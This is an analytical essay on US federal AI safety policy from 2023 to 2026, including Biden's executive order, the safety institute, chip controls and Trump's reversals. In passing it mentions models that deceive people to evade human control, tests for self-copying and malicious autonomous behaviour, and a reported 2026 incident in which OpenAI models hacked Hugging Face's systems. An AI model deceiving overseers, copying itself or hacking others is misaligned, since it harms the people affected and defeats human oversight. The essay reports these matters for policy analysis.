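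The recent history of CAISI partly tests these claims. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the center hired a director in April 2026 who was fired within days. Stanciuc's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026) reported in July that his successor, Chris Fall, had resigned after three months. In November the center still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

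The center was also losing some of its independence. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a news report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. According to the Associated Press story that ABC News carried, some critics feared that the White House might alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money.

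Supporters of the competence argument had predicted this kind of turnover. The turnover is good evidence that the government lost expertise it could have kept. It is weaker evidence that the risk of catastrophe rose, because testing by a small, voluntary center might not have prevented a catastrophe. No one can know how well the center would have done under Harris, either.

### Stability and China

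Labenz's case against Trump on The Cognitive Revolution was mostly about China. He expected Trump to escalate tensions and put his own domestic political interests first. Labenz thought conflict with China would be a disaster and did not accept that it was inevitable. He considered it far less likely that Americans' grandchildren would grow up speaking Chinese than that AI would destroy the world. He also thought that a runaway AI in the next few years was at least ten times as likely to come from the US as from China. If so, a president's ability to restrain American companies matters more than the ability to intimidate China.

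An agreement with China would require each side to believe the other's promises. Labenz thought Trump might be credible when making threats but not when promising to keep a deal, and cited Trump's withdrawal from the Iran nuclear agreement. Labenz wanted "a steady hand" who would act predictably and might accept arms-control deals even if they were politically damaging.

He was not enthusiastic about Harris, because she had not impressed him on AI and her rhetoric on China depressed him. He also thought the Biden administration had been wrong to cut off China's supply of advanced chips so early. Demand was growing exponentially, so most of the chips the US might ever sell to China had yet to be sold, and Washington could have saved the cutoff as a threat for later. Lintz also wanted competent government, but he disagreed about the chip controls, which were one of the administration's main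 AI policies. He cited them as evidence that Biden's team could handle a complex problem.

Labenz's example of great leadership complicates his argument. As he understood it, President John F. Kennedy overruled his military advisers during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and insisted that the US would not be the first to escalate to nuclear war. Labenz feared that Trump would likewise ignore expert advice. He acknowledged that a president's personal authority can help or hurt, but he still preferred someone who would listen to the experts, even though they could be wrong, to betting that Trump would overrule them for the better.

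This preference makes most sense if the default path is survivable, and Labenz gave a reason to think it is. He said the best models in 2024 understood human ethics quite well and each generation seemed a little better aligned than the last, which was more than most safety researchers had expected five or ten years earlier. He did not think the trend was sure to continue. He also did not oppose restrictions in principle, and expected that at some point he would want companies to stop making their models more capable until people understood them better.

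### Objections to the argument

Hammond thought that competent people in a Democratic administration would work on the wrong problems. In *The EA case for Trump 2024*, he predicted that the party's interest groups would focus it on bias and discrimination and would resist the reforms that AI made necessary. He asked whether readers would "entrust the future of humanity to Randi Weingarten", the leader of a teachers' union. On the podcast he said that Democrats had invited Weingarten to the Senate's first forum on AI, while Republicans had invited Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. He thought it would hardly matter if Harris became convinced of the danger, because her coalition would limit what she could do about it.

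Labenz largely agreed about the unions. He could easily imagine interest groups blocking useful applications of AI, and he did not want to defend a policy of consulting all of them. But he was just as wary of an ideological approach, because he thought people had to study AI systems on their own terms instead of fitting them into an existing worldview. He also did not think Hammond's description of a party driven by ideas fit the Republicans in Congress.

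Harris's views were hard to read. One commenter on Hammond's essay thought the Biden administration had acted on AI largely in spite of her. Another suggested that she might take extinction seriously but find it easier to build support for regulation by talking about problems that voters already had. The second reading fits somewhat better with what she told an audience in Seoul in October 2026, that "the window is shutting" for putting safeguards in place (Shim, 2026, *Kamala Harris warns window closing for AI safeguards, urges US-China cooperation*). But she was out of office by then and AI was much more capable, so the speech is weak evidence of what she would have done as president in 2025.

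Companies can lobby Democrats too. A reader asked Lintz how likely AI companies were to get a Harris administration to kill safety policies, as had happened to California's bill, and whether this greatly reduced the value of electing her. Competent staff cannot prevent lobbying, but they can make it harder for a company to settle a policy in one conversation with the president, because agency lawyers and technical experts have to sign off on it. Those same people can also delay an urgently needed restriction.

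A capable government might also be better at speeding AI up. Chatham House expected rivalry with China, the technology industry's aims and a growing focus on national security to shape policy under either candidate. An administration that approved power plants quickly and ran its research programs well could leave less time for alignment work. Its staff might also be the first to notice a problem, but that would help only if their superiors were willing to slow down. Someone who thinks speed is the main danger could accept all of Lintz's ratings and still conclude that Harris was the riskier choice.

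One commenter on Hammond's essay rejected the ratings, arguing that Trump was the more competent executive because he delegated more and was readier to fire people. The commenter's best evidence was the Abraham Accords, agreements between Israel and several Arab states that Trump's first administration helped to negotiate. But firing people improves an administration only if they were bad at their jobs, and the commenter acknowledged that Trump sometimes put loyalty ahead of competence. Another commenter pointed out that many traditional conservatives had joined Trump's first administration hoping to influence him, and that he had dismissed them. Safety advocates who hoped to influence Trump would have faced the same problem.

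### Three months into the second term

In April 2025, *Three Months In, Evaluating Three Rationalist Cases for Trump*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, revisited three arguments from before the election, including Hammond's. "Rationalist" refers to the community around LessWrong, whose members try to reason carefully about evidence and probability. Of the other two, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, had hoped that a new elite from Silicon Valley would reinvigorate Washington. Richard Hanania, a political writer, disliked much about modern conservatism but expected Republicans to be better for markets.

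The author thought Ngo was right that Trump would threaten the left's hold on institutions, but that his hope for a government led by technologists looked like wishful thinking. Hanania had expected tariffs much like those of the first term. By April he was calling his vote for Trump a mistake, though the author noted that financial markets had not priced in the tariffs either. Hammond's arguments were not very specific, but he got the focus on competing with China that he wanted. To show that AI safety was not a partisan issue, he also cited a poll in which 64 percent of Republican voters supported Biden's AI order. Trump revoked that order as soon as he took office.

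Hammond said that "we've been mostly sampling from the left tail", the bad end of the range of possible outcomes, but that it was too soon to tell. That is a fair answer, since he had predicted both very high highs and very low lows, and three months of lows do not rule out a high later. Predicting both also makes his forecast hard to test. One commenter complained that the post contained little evaluation, and its author replied that it was meant to look only at what the new evidence showed.

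The author mainly criticized all three writers for underrating Trump as an individual and relying too much on his party's past behavior. Hammond had told Labenz that people put "too much stake into the person" and should look instead at the groups that would come to power. If the criticism is right, it weakens both Hammond's case that Republican ideology would produce good AI policy and the assurance that advisers would hold Trump back. During the first term, the economic adviser Gary Cohn allegedly took trade documents off Trump's desk twice, and the author saw no sign of anyone doing the same in the second term. Trump now had more of the personal discretion that the variance argument depends on, but by April 2025 his clearest use of it was tariffs.

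## What changed in 2023 and 2024, and how each side reads it

Most of the federal AI policy that Trump could keep or discard in January 2025 was less than two years old. Biden's officials had built it without a new law from Congress. They began with promises from companies, then added a reporting requirement, a testing body and instructions to the security agencies. The value of each step depends on what it required anyone to do.

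### Promises from the companies

In July 2023, seven companies agreed to voluntary commitments. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks* (2023) contains eight pledges.

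In the pledge closest to alignment, the companies promised to red-team every major new model the pledges covered, which means having their own staff and outside experts attack it to find flaws. The testers would check, among other things, whether a model could help someone build a weapon and whether it could copy itself. The companies also promised to guard unreleased model weights against theft, to share information about dangerous capabilities with each other and with governments, and to publish reports on what their new models could and could not do. The other four pledges were to reward outsiders who found flaws, to label AI-generated images and sound, to study harms such as bias, and to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer.

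Where the pledges mentioned particular models, they covered only future models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and everything else then available. No pledge required a company to hold back a model that did badly in testing. EPIC, a privacy group, noted that there was no way to hold the companies accountable.

The White House called the commitments "only a first step" and said that managing the risks would take new laws and enforcement. The companies intended to keep their promises until regulation covered the same issues. In CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), defense analyst Paul Scharre called the commitments a valuable step that "must lead towards future binding regulations". Eight more companies signed in September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from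 Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the pledges a "bridge to government action" and said an executive order was on the way. In July 2024, Apple became the sixteenth company to sign.

### The October 2023 executive order

Biden signed the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on October 30. It fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, and much of it concerns discrimination, workers, consumer protection and the government's own use of AI. The most important part for catastrophic risk is a short section under which the Commerce Department had to require companies to report on "dual-use foundation models".

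To qualify, a model had to be general-purpose, contain at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The examples included helping amateurs make biological weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception. A model that deceives people to escape their control is misaligned, so the order covered misalignment, though only in one line.

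Companies had to tell the government which models they were training or planning to train, who held the finished weights, how they protected both from theft, what they had done to make the models safer, and how the models had performed in red-team tests.

A model's abilities are hard to predict before training, so the order used computing power as a stand-in until the Commerce Department set its own criteria. The order covered general models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³.

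Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report any that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. Running at full theoretical speed, a cluster of exactly that size would take about 12 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, and real clusters run more slowly. The government would therefore probably have heard about a new cluster before anyone finished training a reportable model on it.

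The order did not require a company to get a license, pass a test or delay a release. A company could have reported that its new model was good at designing pathogens and then released it anyway. At first, the order did not clearly require any testing either. Until the government published guidance on red-teaming, a company only had to report the results of tests it had already chosen to run.

The reporting duty was still the strongest rule in the order, because it rested on the Defense Production Act, which let it bind private companies. Brookings called it "one of the only legally binding transparency mechanisms" for developers of the most powerful models. Critics at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, objected to using a Cold War defense law this way. Biden relied on emergency powers rather than the Act when he told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American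 cloud companies to report any foreigner renting their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

The rest of the order mostly gave tasks to federal agencies. In July 2024, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) said agencies had finished on time every task due within 270 days. Defense One (2024) mentions two results: guidance on the government's use of AI in areas such as benefits, and a rule against discrimination by AI in health programs. Both may be worthwhile, but neither has much to do with losing control of a frontier model.

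### A testing institute that could not demand tests

Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in November 2023. About ten months later, the institute reached its first agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI would give it access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the agreements were not legally binding.

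Biden's last major step before the November 5 election came on October 24, 2024. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) made the institute the government's main contact with AI developers for voluntary testing. Within 180 days, the institute was to seek preliminary tests of at least two frontier models before their release, "subject to private sector cooperation". The tests would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, behave maliciously on its own, or automate the development of other models able to do these things.

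Other agencies would do the classified testing. The National Security Agency had 120 days to develop classified tests of how much a model could help with hacking. The Energy Department was to assess a frontier model's knowledge of nuclear and radiological weapons within 30 days of receiving it. If officials concluded that a model could seriously harm the public, the institute would tell the developer and pass on any recommendations, but the memorandum gave the institute no power to enforce them.

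Almost all the deadlines fell under the next president. Even the 90-day tasks were not due until January 22, 2025, two days after Biden left office, and the institute had until April to test the two models. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, welcomed the memorandum as progress in its *FLI Statement on White House National Security Memorandum* (2024), but asked for "compulsory requirements for safe AI" whoever won the election.

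The memorandum also aimed to speed up AI development in the US. It directed officials to build data centers faster and look for ways to process visas for AI specialists more quickly, and it warned that the US could otherwise lose ground to its competitors.

### Controls on chips

Export controls on chips had the most legal force of any AI policy in these years, and both parties supported them. According to Brookings, Trump's Commerce Department restricted sales to the Chinese company Huawei in 2019. In 2020 it extended the restrictions to SMIC, China's leading state-owned chipmaker, and stopped licensing exports of equipment for making the most advanced chips. Biden imposed much broader restrictions in 2022 and tightened them in 2023.

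The export controls bound companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment, and depended on cooperation from the Netherlands and Japan, which also supply that equipment. They could slow Chinese developers but not American ones. Biden also reopened talks with Beijing about AI risk. People who worry about an arms race could therefore find his China policy both encouraging and alarming.

| Measure | Who had to comply | What it required | Who could end it |
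|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments, from July 2023 | Nobody, though 16 companies had signed by July 2024 | Red-teaming, security and public reports | Each company, for itself |
| Reporting under the October 2023 order | Developers of the largest models and owners of the largest clusters | Information on training, security and test results | The next president |
| Testing agreements, August 2024 | Nobody, though Anthropic and OpenAI had signed | Access to new models | Either side |
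| National security memorandum, October 2024 | Federal agencies | Building up tests and seeking models to try them on | The next president |
| Chip export controls, 2022 and 2023 | Sellers of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | Licenses for restricted exports to China | The Commerce Department |

### What legislators left undone

The Senate held nine forums on AI with experts, and in May 2024 a bipartisan group of senators published a "roadmap" for guardrails and billions of dollars in investment. Neither the forums nor the roadmap led to a law on catastrophic AI risk.

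In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations, the same computing threshold as in Biden's order. The bill would have required developers to write a safety plan before training such a model, keep the ability to shut it down completely, get yearly outside audits, and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

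Unlike Biden's order, the bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who broke the rules.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored it. Elon Musk and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed the bill in late September. He objected that it singled out the largest models, when smaller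 ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in risky settings.

Newsom's veto is probably the best evidence from these two years for the claim that ordinary politicians won't restrict dangerous AI. Well-known scientists supported the bill, but he sided with most of the industry. However, the legislators who passed it were also ordinary politicians, and California has since adopted a narrower law.

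### What Trump said

Five weeks after Biden signed his order, Trump promised to cancel it. At a rally in Iowa on December 2, 2023, he claimed that Biden's homeland security secretary had admitted to "weaponizing artificial intelligence to target American citizens for political speech". He then said that on his first day in office he would cancel the order and "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens", according to Roll Call's transcript, *Donald Trump Speech Campaign Rally Cedar Rapids Iowa* (2023). The ban he proposed covered only the use of AI for censorship and would not have restricted what any model could do.

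His best-known remark about the danger of AI came two months later, in an interview with Maria Bartiromo of Fox Business. When she asked about a central bank digital currency, Trump called it dangerous, then brought up AI himself as even worse, "because there's no real solution". The Washington Times (2024) quotes his example, a fake video in which he seemed to endorse a product. He worried that such fakes could play a part in wars. He added that something had to be done about it, "and it has to be done fast", according to a CoinDesk report republished by Cryptonewz (2024).

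Trump called AI "alarming" in June 2024 on a podcast hosted by the YouTuber Logan Paul. The longer quotation in Washington Examiner's *Social media influencer Logan Paul interviews former President Donald Trump* shows that he was again talking about a fake advertisement. TIME's *Trump Worries AI Deepfakes Could Trigger Nuclear War* (2024) reports that he also imagined a fake video of the president announcing a missile launch, which might lead a rival to fire first and could kill a great many people. He had asked Musk whether the rival could tell the video was fake, and Musk reportedly said there was no way.

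A nuclear war started by a fake video would be an AI catastrophe caused by people misusing AI to deceive others. A ban on training more powerful models would do little to prevent one, since the tools for making convincing fakes already existed. In the same interview, Trump called AI a "superpower" and said the US had to lead China. He worried that environmentalists would hold the country back by objecting to the electricity AI needs. He also said the "super geniuses" in San Francisco who had explained AI to him had given his campaign $12 million.

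In July, the Republican Party made the promise to repeal Biden's order official. In its platform, which Fortune quotes, the party called the order "dangerous" and said it imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". Republicans would instead support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The campaign did not respond when reporters asked for details. Trump mentioned AI once in his 92-minute convention speech, saying it would need twice the electricity then available in the country.

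Allies of Trump at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank led by people from his first administration, were more specific. They had written the draft order that Hammond and Labenz argued over, which leaked that month. According to the Center for AI Safety, the draft called for "Manhattan Projects" for military technology and for protecting AI systems from foreign adversaries. Better security would make a dangerous model harder to steal, but the rest of the draft would probably have sped up American AI. The think tank was separate from the campaign, so the draft showed only what some people close to Trump wanted.

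JD Vance, Trump's running mate, told a Senate hearing that talk of AI's dangers was being used to justify rules that would protect the biggest companies from competition. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz disliked the computing thresholds in Biden's order and named the order as one reason for supporting Trump. They had discussed it with him over dinner.

Little about Trump's AI policy in his first term was unusual. He signed an order promoting AI research in 2019 and another on the government's use of AI in 2020. According to Scientific American, the 2020 order directed agencies to be able to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" an AI system that stopped behaving as intended. Alignment researchers want something similar for frontier models, but the order applied only to the government's own software. Biden kept these policies. Aaron Cooper of the Software Alliance,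 an industry group, told reporters that the two administrations had been much alike on AI.

### Harris and public opinion

In a London speech in November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order, Harris said that harms to individuals can feel existential. Her examples were an elderly man who loses his health coverage because of a faulty algorithm and a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit fake images. She also acknowledged threats to humanity and wanted governments to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", according to Fortune. Alondra Nelson, a former Biden science adviser, thought the speech broadened the conversation.

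Harris's actions are somewhat better evidence than the speech. In the spring of 2023, she called in the heads of the leading AI companies, which helped produce the voluntary commitments. Neither candidate proposed slowing AI down, and in her September 2024 debate with Trump, Harris said the country had to invest so that "we win the race on AI, on quantum computing".

Voters might have accepted more caution than either of them offered. In a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, majorities of both Republicans and Democrats preferred a "careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The Center for AI Safety took this as a sign that the partisan split might be an aberration.

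The poll suggests that a president of either party could have restricted AI without angering most of the party's voters, but it doesn't show that those voters would have rewarded a restriction. "Careful" is an easy word to agree with, and the question did not mention the possible downsides of caution. AI was also not among voters' top concerns in 2024, so a president had little to gain from acting on the poll.

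### How each side reads the record

People who want a competent administration can point out that at the start of 2023, no federal institute tested frontier models and no developer had a specific duty to report on them. About eighteen months after Harris met the company heads, the government had a testing institute, access to new models from two leading developers and a plan for classified tests, and it required developers to report the largest training runs.

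The steps also built on each other. In July 2023, companies promised to check whether their models could copy themselves. The October order required them to report the results of any such test, and the 2024 memorandum directed the institute to look for malicious behavior by models acting on their own. If officials had continued at this pace, they might have had good tests, and people who could interpret them, before a model became dangerous enough to need stopping.

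This is good evidence that Biden's officials could carry out a plan, but much weaker evidence that the plan reduced the risk of catastrophe, because the institute had only just gained access to new models when Biden's term ended. More time would not necessarily have made the tests compulsory. The White House had said from the beginning that compulsory tests would take new laws, and Congress had not passed any. Brookings expected that Harris, without help from Congress, would be limited to the same executive powers as Biden.

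Someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years can look at the same two years and see mostly documents with little force. The Biden administration gave AI "the highest urgency" but gave no official the power to stop a model. The closest it came was a reporting duty, which the next president could cancel with a signature. On this view, Biden's term shows that about the most conventional politics can do is not enough.

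The frontier models of 2024 were not clearly dangerous enough to ban, so the lack of a ban is weak evidence of what Biden or Harris would have done about a more alarming model. A government that planned to restrict AI eventually would probably start by finding out who was training what. Reporting requirements alone can also change behavior, because a company that has to tell the government about a frightening test result has a reason to fix the problem first.

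Biden's order was easy to cancel, but that is also an odd reason to prefer the candidate who had promised to cancel it. A better complaint is that Biden invited the backlash by acting alone. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued this in the Washington Examiner's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, saying the White House should not have tried to make AI law "by executive decree". Because the order came from a Democratic president, it was easy for Republicans to oppose AI safety rules that their own voters might have liked. But Congress was not close to passing anything, so without the order there might have been no federal rules at all.

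The hope that Trump could be persuaded had some basis. He found AI frightening, he had no detailed policy of his own, and his remarks about it seemed to come from things he had seen and people he had met. Brookings thought a second Trump administration might keep something like the voluntary commitments and would probably still pay attention to extreme dangers such as biological weapons. But many of the people explaining AI to Trump were investors who wanted fewer rules. He never said in these remarks that a model might escape human control, or that anyone should stop building more powerful ones.

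Trump was predictable on Biden's AI order. He rescinded it on January 20, 2025, as he had promised, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). At least for his first day in office, that promise was a better guide to what he would do than anything he had said about how dangerous AI was.

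## Does an erratic president in fact restrict AI? The record since January 2025

Between January 2025 and December 2026, the Trump administration removed much of the federal oversight of advanced AI and then restored some of it. Its main actions on AI models in 2025 all loosened control or tried to. From spring 2026, most of its main actions tightened control, usually slightly. The administration treated chip exports to China differently, adding one restriction in April 2025 and substantially relaxing restrictions twice later that year.

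| Date | Move | Effect on control | What came just before |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's AI order | Looser | His campaign promise to do so |
| April 2025 | Officials require a license to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China | Tighter | A tariff war with China |
| May to July 2025 | The administration backs a ten-year ban on state AI laws | Looser, but the attempt fails | A surge of state AI bills |
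| June 2025 | The Commerce Department renames AISI as CAISI | Slightly looser | Months of official scorn for "AI safety" |
| July 2025 | Officials let H20 sales resume | Looser | Trade talks, and lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive |
| July 2025 | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan | Looser overall | An order from January asking for a plan |
| December 2025 | Trump approves sales of the stronger H200 chip to China | Looser | A trade truce with China |
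| December 2025 | Trump signs an order against state AI laws | Looser | Congress again declines to ban them |
| Spring 2026 | The White House opposes wider access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview | Tighter | Evidence of the model's hacking ability |
| Spring 2026 | The Justice Department joins a suit against Colorado's AI law | Looser | The December order |
| May 2026 | Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to early government testing | Slightly tighter | Mythos Preview |
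| May 21, 2026 | Trump cancels the signing of an order on testing | Looser | Calls from David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg |
| June 2, 2026 | Trump signs a weaker version | Slightly tighter | Edits that met some of the industry's objections |
| June 12, 2026 | The Commerce Department restricts two Anthropic models | Much tighter | The June 2 order |
| September 29, 2026 | Six companies sign the White House Accord | Slightly tighter | Hacking by AI agents, with midterm elections five weeks away |
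| October 4, 2026 | Trump creates an AI task force | No direct change | The Accord |
| December 3, 2026 | The companies accept deadlines under the Accord | Slightly tighter | A meeting with the task force |

### Loosening in 2025

Three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed another that told officials to review what agencies had done under the old one and to write a new plan. Developers no longer had to report their largest training runs. Vice President Vance has at least been predictable in his suspicion of AI companies that ask for regulation. In Paris, less than three weeks after the second order, he suggested that they might want to crush their future competitors, according to Platformer, much as he had told the Senate in 2024. In September 2026 he said that their requests felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse" (Boak, 2026, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK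 conspiracy'*).

When the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute in June 2025, Secretary Howard Lutnick said its standards would no longer limit innovators, though its tests were voluntary and had never limited anyone. The renamed center kept testing models for skills such as hacking, so the administration could still send new models there when it became worried about them a year later.

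The AI Action Plan followed in July. CIO Dive, a trade publication, counted more than 90 policy actions in it and quoted Trump's promise to do "whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) lists the three orders Trump signed to go with it, which dealt with "woke" AI in government, permits for data centers, and exports of American AI. The plan did contain some alignment policy. It recommended research on how models reach their outputs and how people can control them, and government testing of frontier models for national security risks. But these were recommendations to agencies and did not bind developers.

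The administration also tried to stop states from writing their own rules. The House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws in May 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Trump's order in December set up a team in the Justice Department to sue states instead. The department later joined a suit by Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Officials also pressed Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop bills that would have required safety measures and transparency from AI companies. This campaign continued while other officials were worrying about Mythos Preview. It fits poorly with the variance argument, because it was a steady effort to prevent restrictions that others wanted to impose.

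### The chip reversals

Chip policy changed direction more sharply. In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within Biden's limits. The requirement stopped the sales. In July, after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant the licenses. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from the sales. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 percent.

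Trump's decisions to restrict the H20 chip in April and allow a far better one in December each fit the state of trade relations with China at the time, though together they look erratic. The April ban came during a rapid exchange of tariffs, and officials later described the H20 as part of the bargaining over Chinese exports of rare-earth minerals. Trump had also said in 2024 that he preferred tariffs to export controls, and taking a share of the revenue from chip sales works rather like a tariff on exports.

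It is hard to say whether the episode helped or hurt alignment. People who fear a race with China might welcome anything that calms relations, but those who want less computing power worldwide would object to the sales. The government reversed the ban within three months, influenced by a company and a trade negotiation, and evidence about AI's dangers played no visible part.

### Mythos Preview and an order signed twelve days late

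Anthropic's Mythos Preview changed the discussion in the spring of 2026 because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic had already limited access to about 50 companies. When it proposed raising the number to 120, the White House objected on security grounds. That may not have been the only motive, because officials also said they doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power left to serve government customers. Anthropic denied that it was short of computing power.

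The administration did not treat similar models alike. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable, according to tests by OpenAI and the British government's AI Security Institute. But Kahn (2026) reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that officials had not given OpenAI's plans for wider access the same scrutiny.

Officials then spent weeks negotiating an executive order that would let companies voluntarily submit their most advanced models for testing before release. They disagreed about how far to go. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the government might set up an approval process like the Food and Drug Administration's for medicines. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media. The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies both wanted to run the tests. Outside the government, former Trump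 adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies asked for mandatory testing.

The White House invited company executives to a signing ceremony for an AI executive order on May 21 and called it off about three hours before it was due to begin. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein's *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026), Sacks, who had left his post as AI czar in March, called the president that morning without telling the officials who had worked on the order. He had reportedly said earlier in the week that he would not oppose it, but he now warned that voluntary testing could turn into a licensing system and slow American companies down. Musk and Zuckerberg had also spoken to Trump within the previous day, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). One of Axios' sources explained the cancellation more simply, saying that Trump "just hates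 regulation".

Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) also cites some sources who said that several chief executives could not attend the signing. That may have contributed to the postponement, but it does not explain why the order was rewritten.

Trump signed the new version on June 2. The draft had offered the government up to 90 days with a model before its public launch. The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, allows up to 30 days before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners". The Washington Times (2026) presents this as a cut from 90 days to 30, but the cut may be smaller, because the partners could have the model for some time before the public does.

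Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. A model that was poor at hacking but deceived its developers would not be covered. Taking part is voluntary, and one clause bars reading the section as authorizing mandatory licensing or approval. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reports that the order gives no specifics on safety testing. In an October 2024 memorandum, Biden had already told the same agency to develop classified hacking tests.

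The June 2 order therefore tightened control only a little. Ten days later the Commerce Department went much further and restricted two Anthropic models.

### From a "SICK conspiracy" to deadlines

In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the computer systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the attack in an essay calling for slower development. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the whole internet. Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman also supported a slower pace.

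Trump rejected the slowdown that the heads of leading AI companies had asked for. He wrote on September 14 that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He said there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers, and that only China was happy about it. Scribner (2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, counted this as his third rejection of new safety rules in three days. Trump also claimed that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". He was defending his own discretion, which the variance argument depends on, but he was doing so to oppose a slowdown.

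Fifteen days later Trump hosted company leaders at the White House, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page agreement provides for internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding". The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, which is close to a definition of alignment. The companies also promised to work on keeping their systems from hacking others in unintended ways.

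The signatories and the president's advisers read the Accord differently. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) reports that Amodei calls it only "a start", while Sacks credits Trump's leadership with getting companies to accept responsibility. The Accord mentions possible future laws but does not commit anyone to them.

On October 4 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" that reports to the president and Wiles, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026). The task force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It has 120 days to do its work. One member, Scott Kupor, said in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) that fixed rules written now could have unintended consequences.

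Kupor and other officials also think outside audits and reports to boards will have serious consequences under securities law. This is plausible up to a point, because securities law punishes companies for misleading investors, and a company that misled them about an audit could face a lawsuit. But a company could describe a dangerous model accurately and still release it.

Trump's remarks on AI regulation in November differed in tone more than in policy. Early in the month he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the US far behind China, according to Reuters. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026). Both statements fit his position since the Accord, which was to accept voluntary audits and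 reject binding rules.

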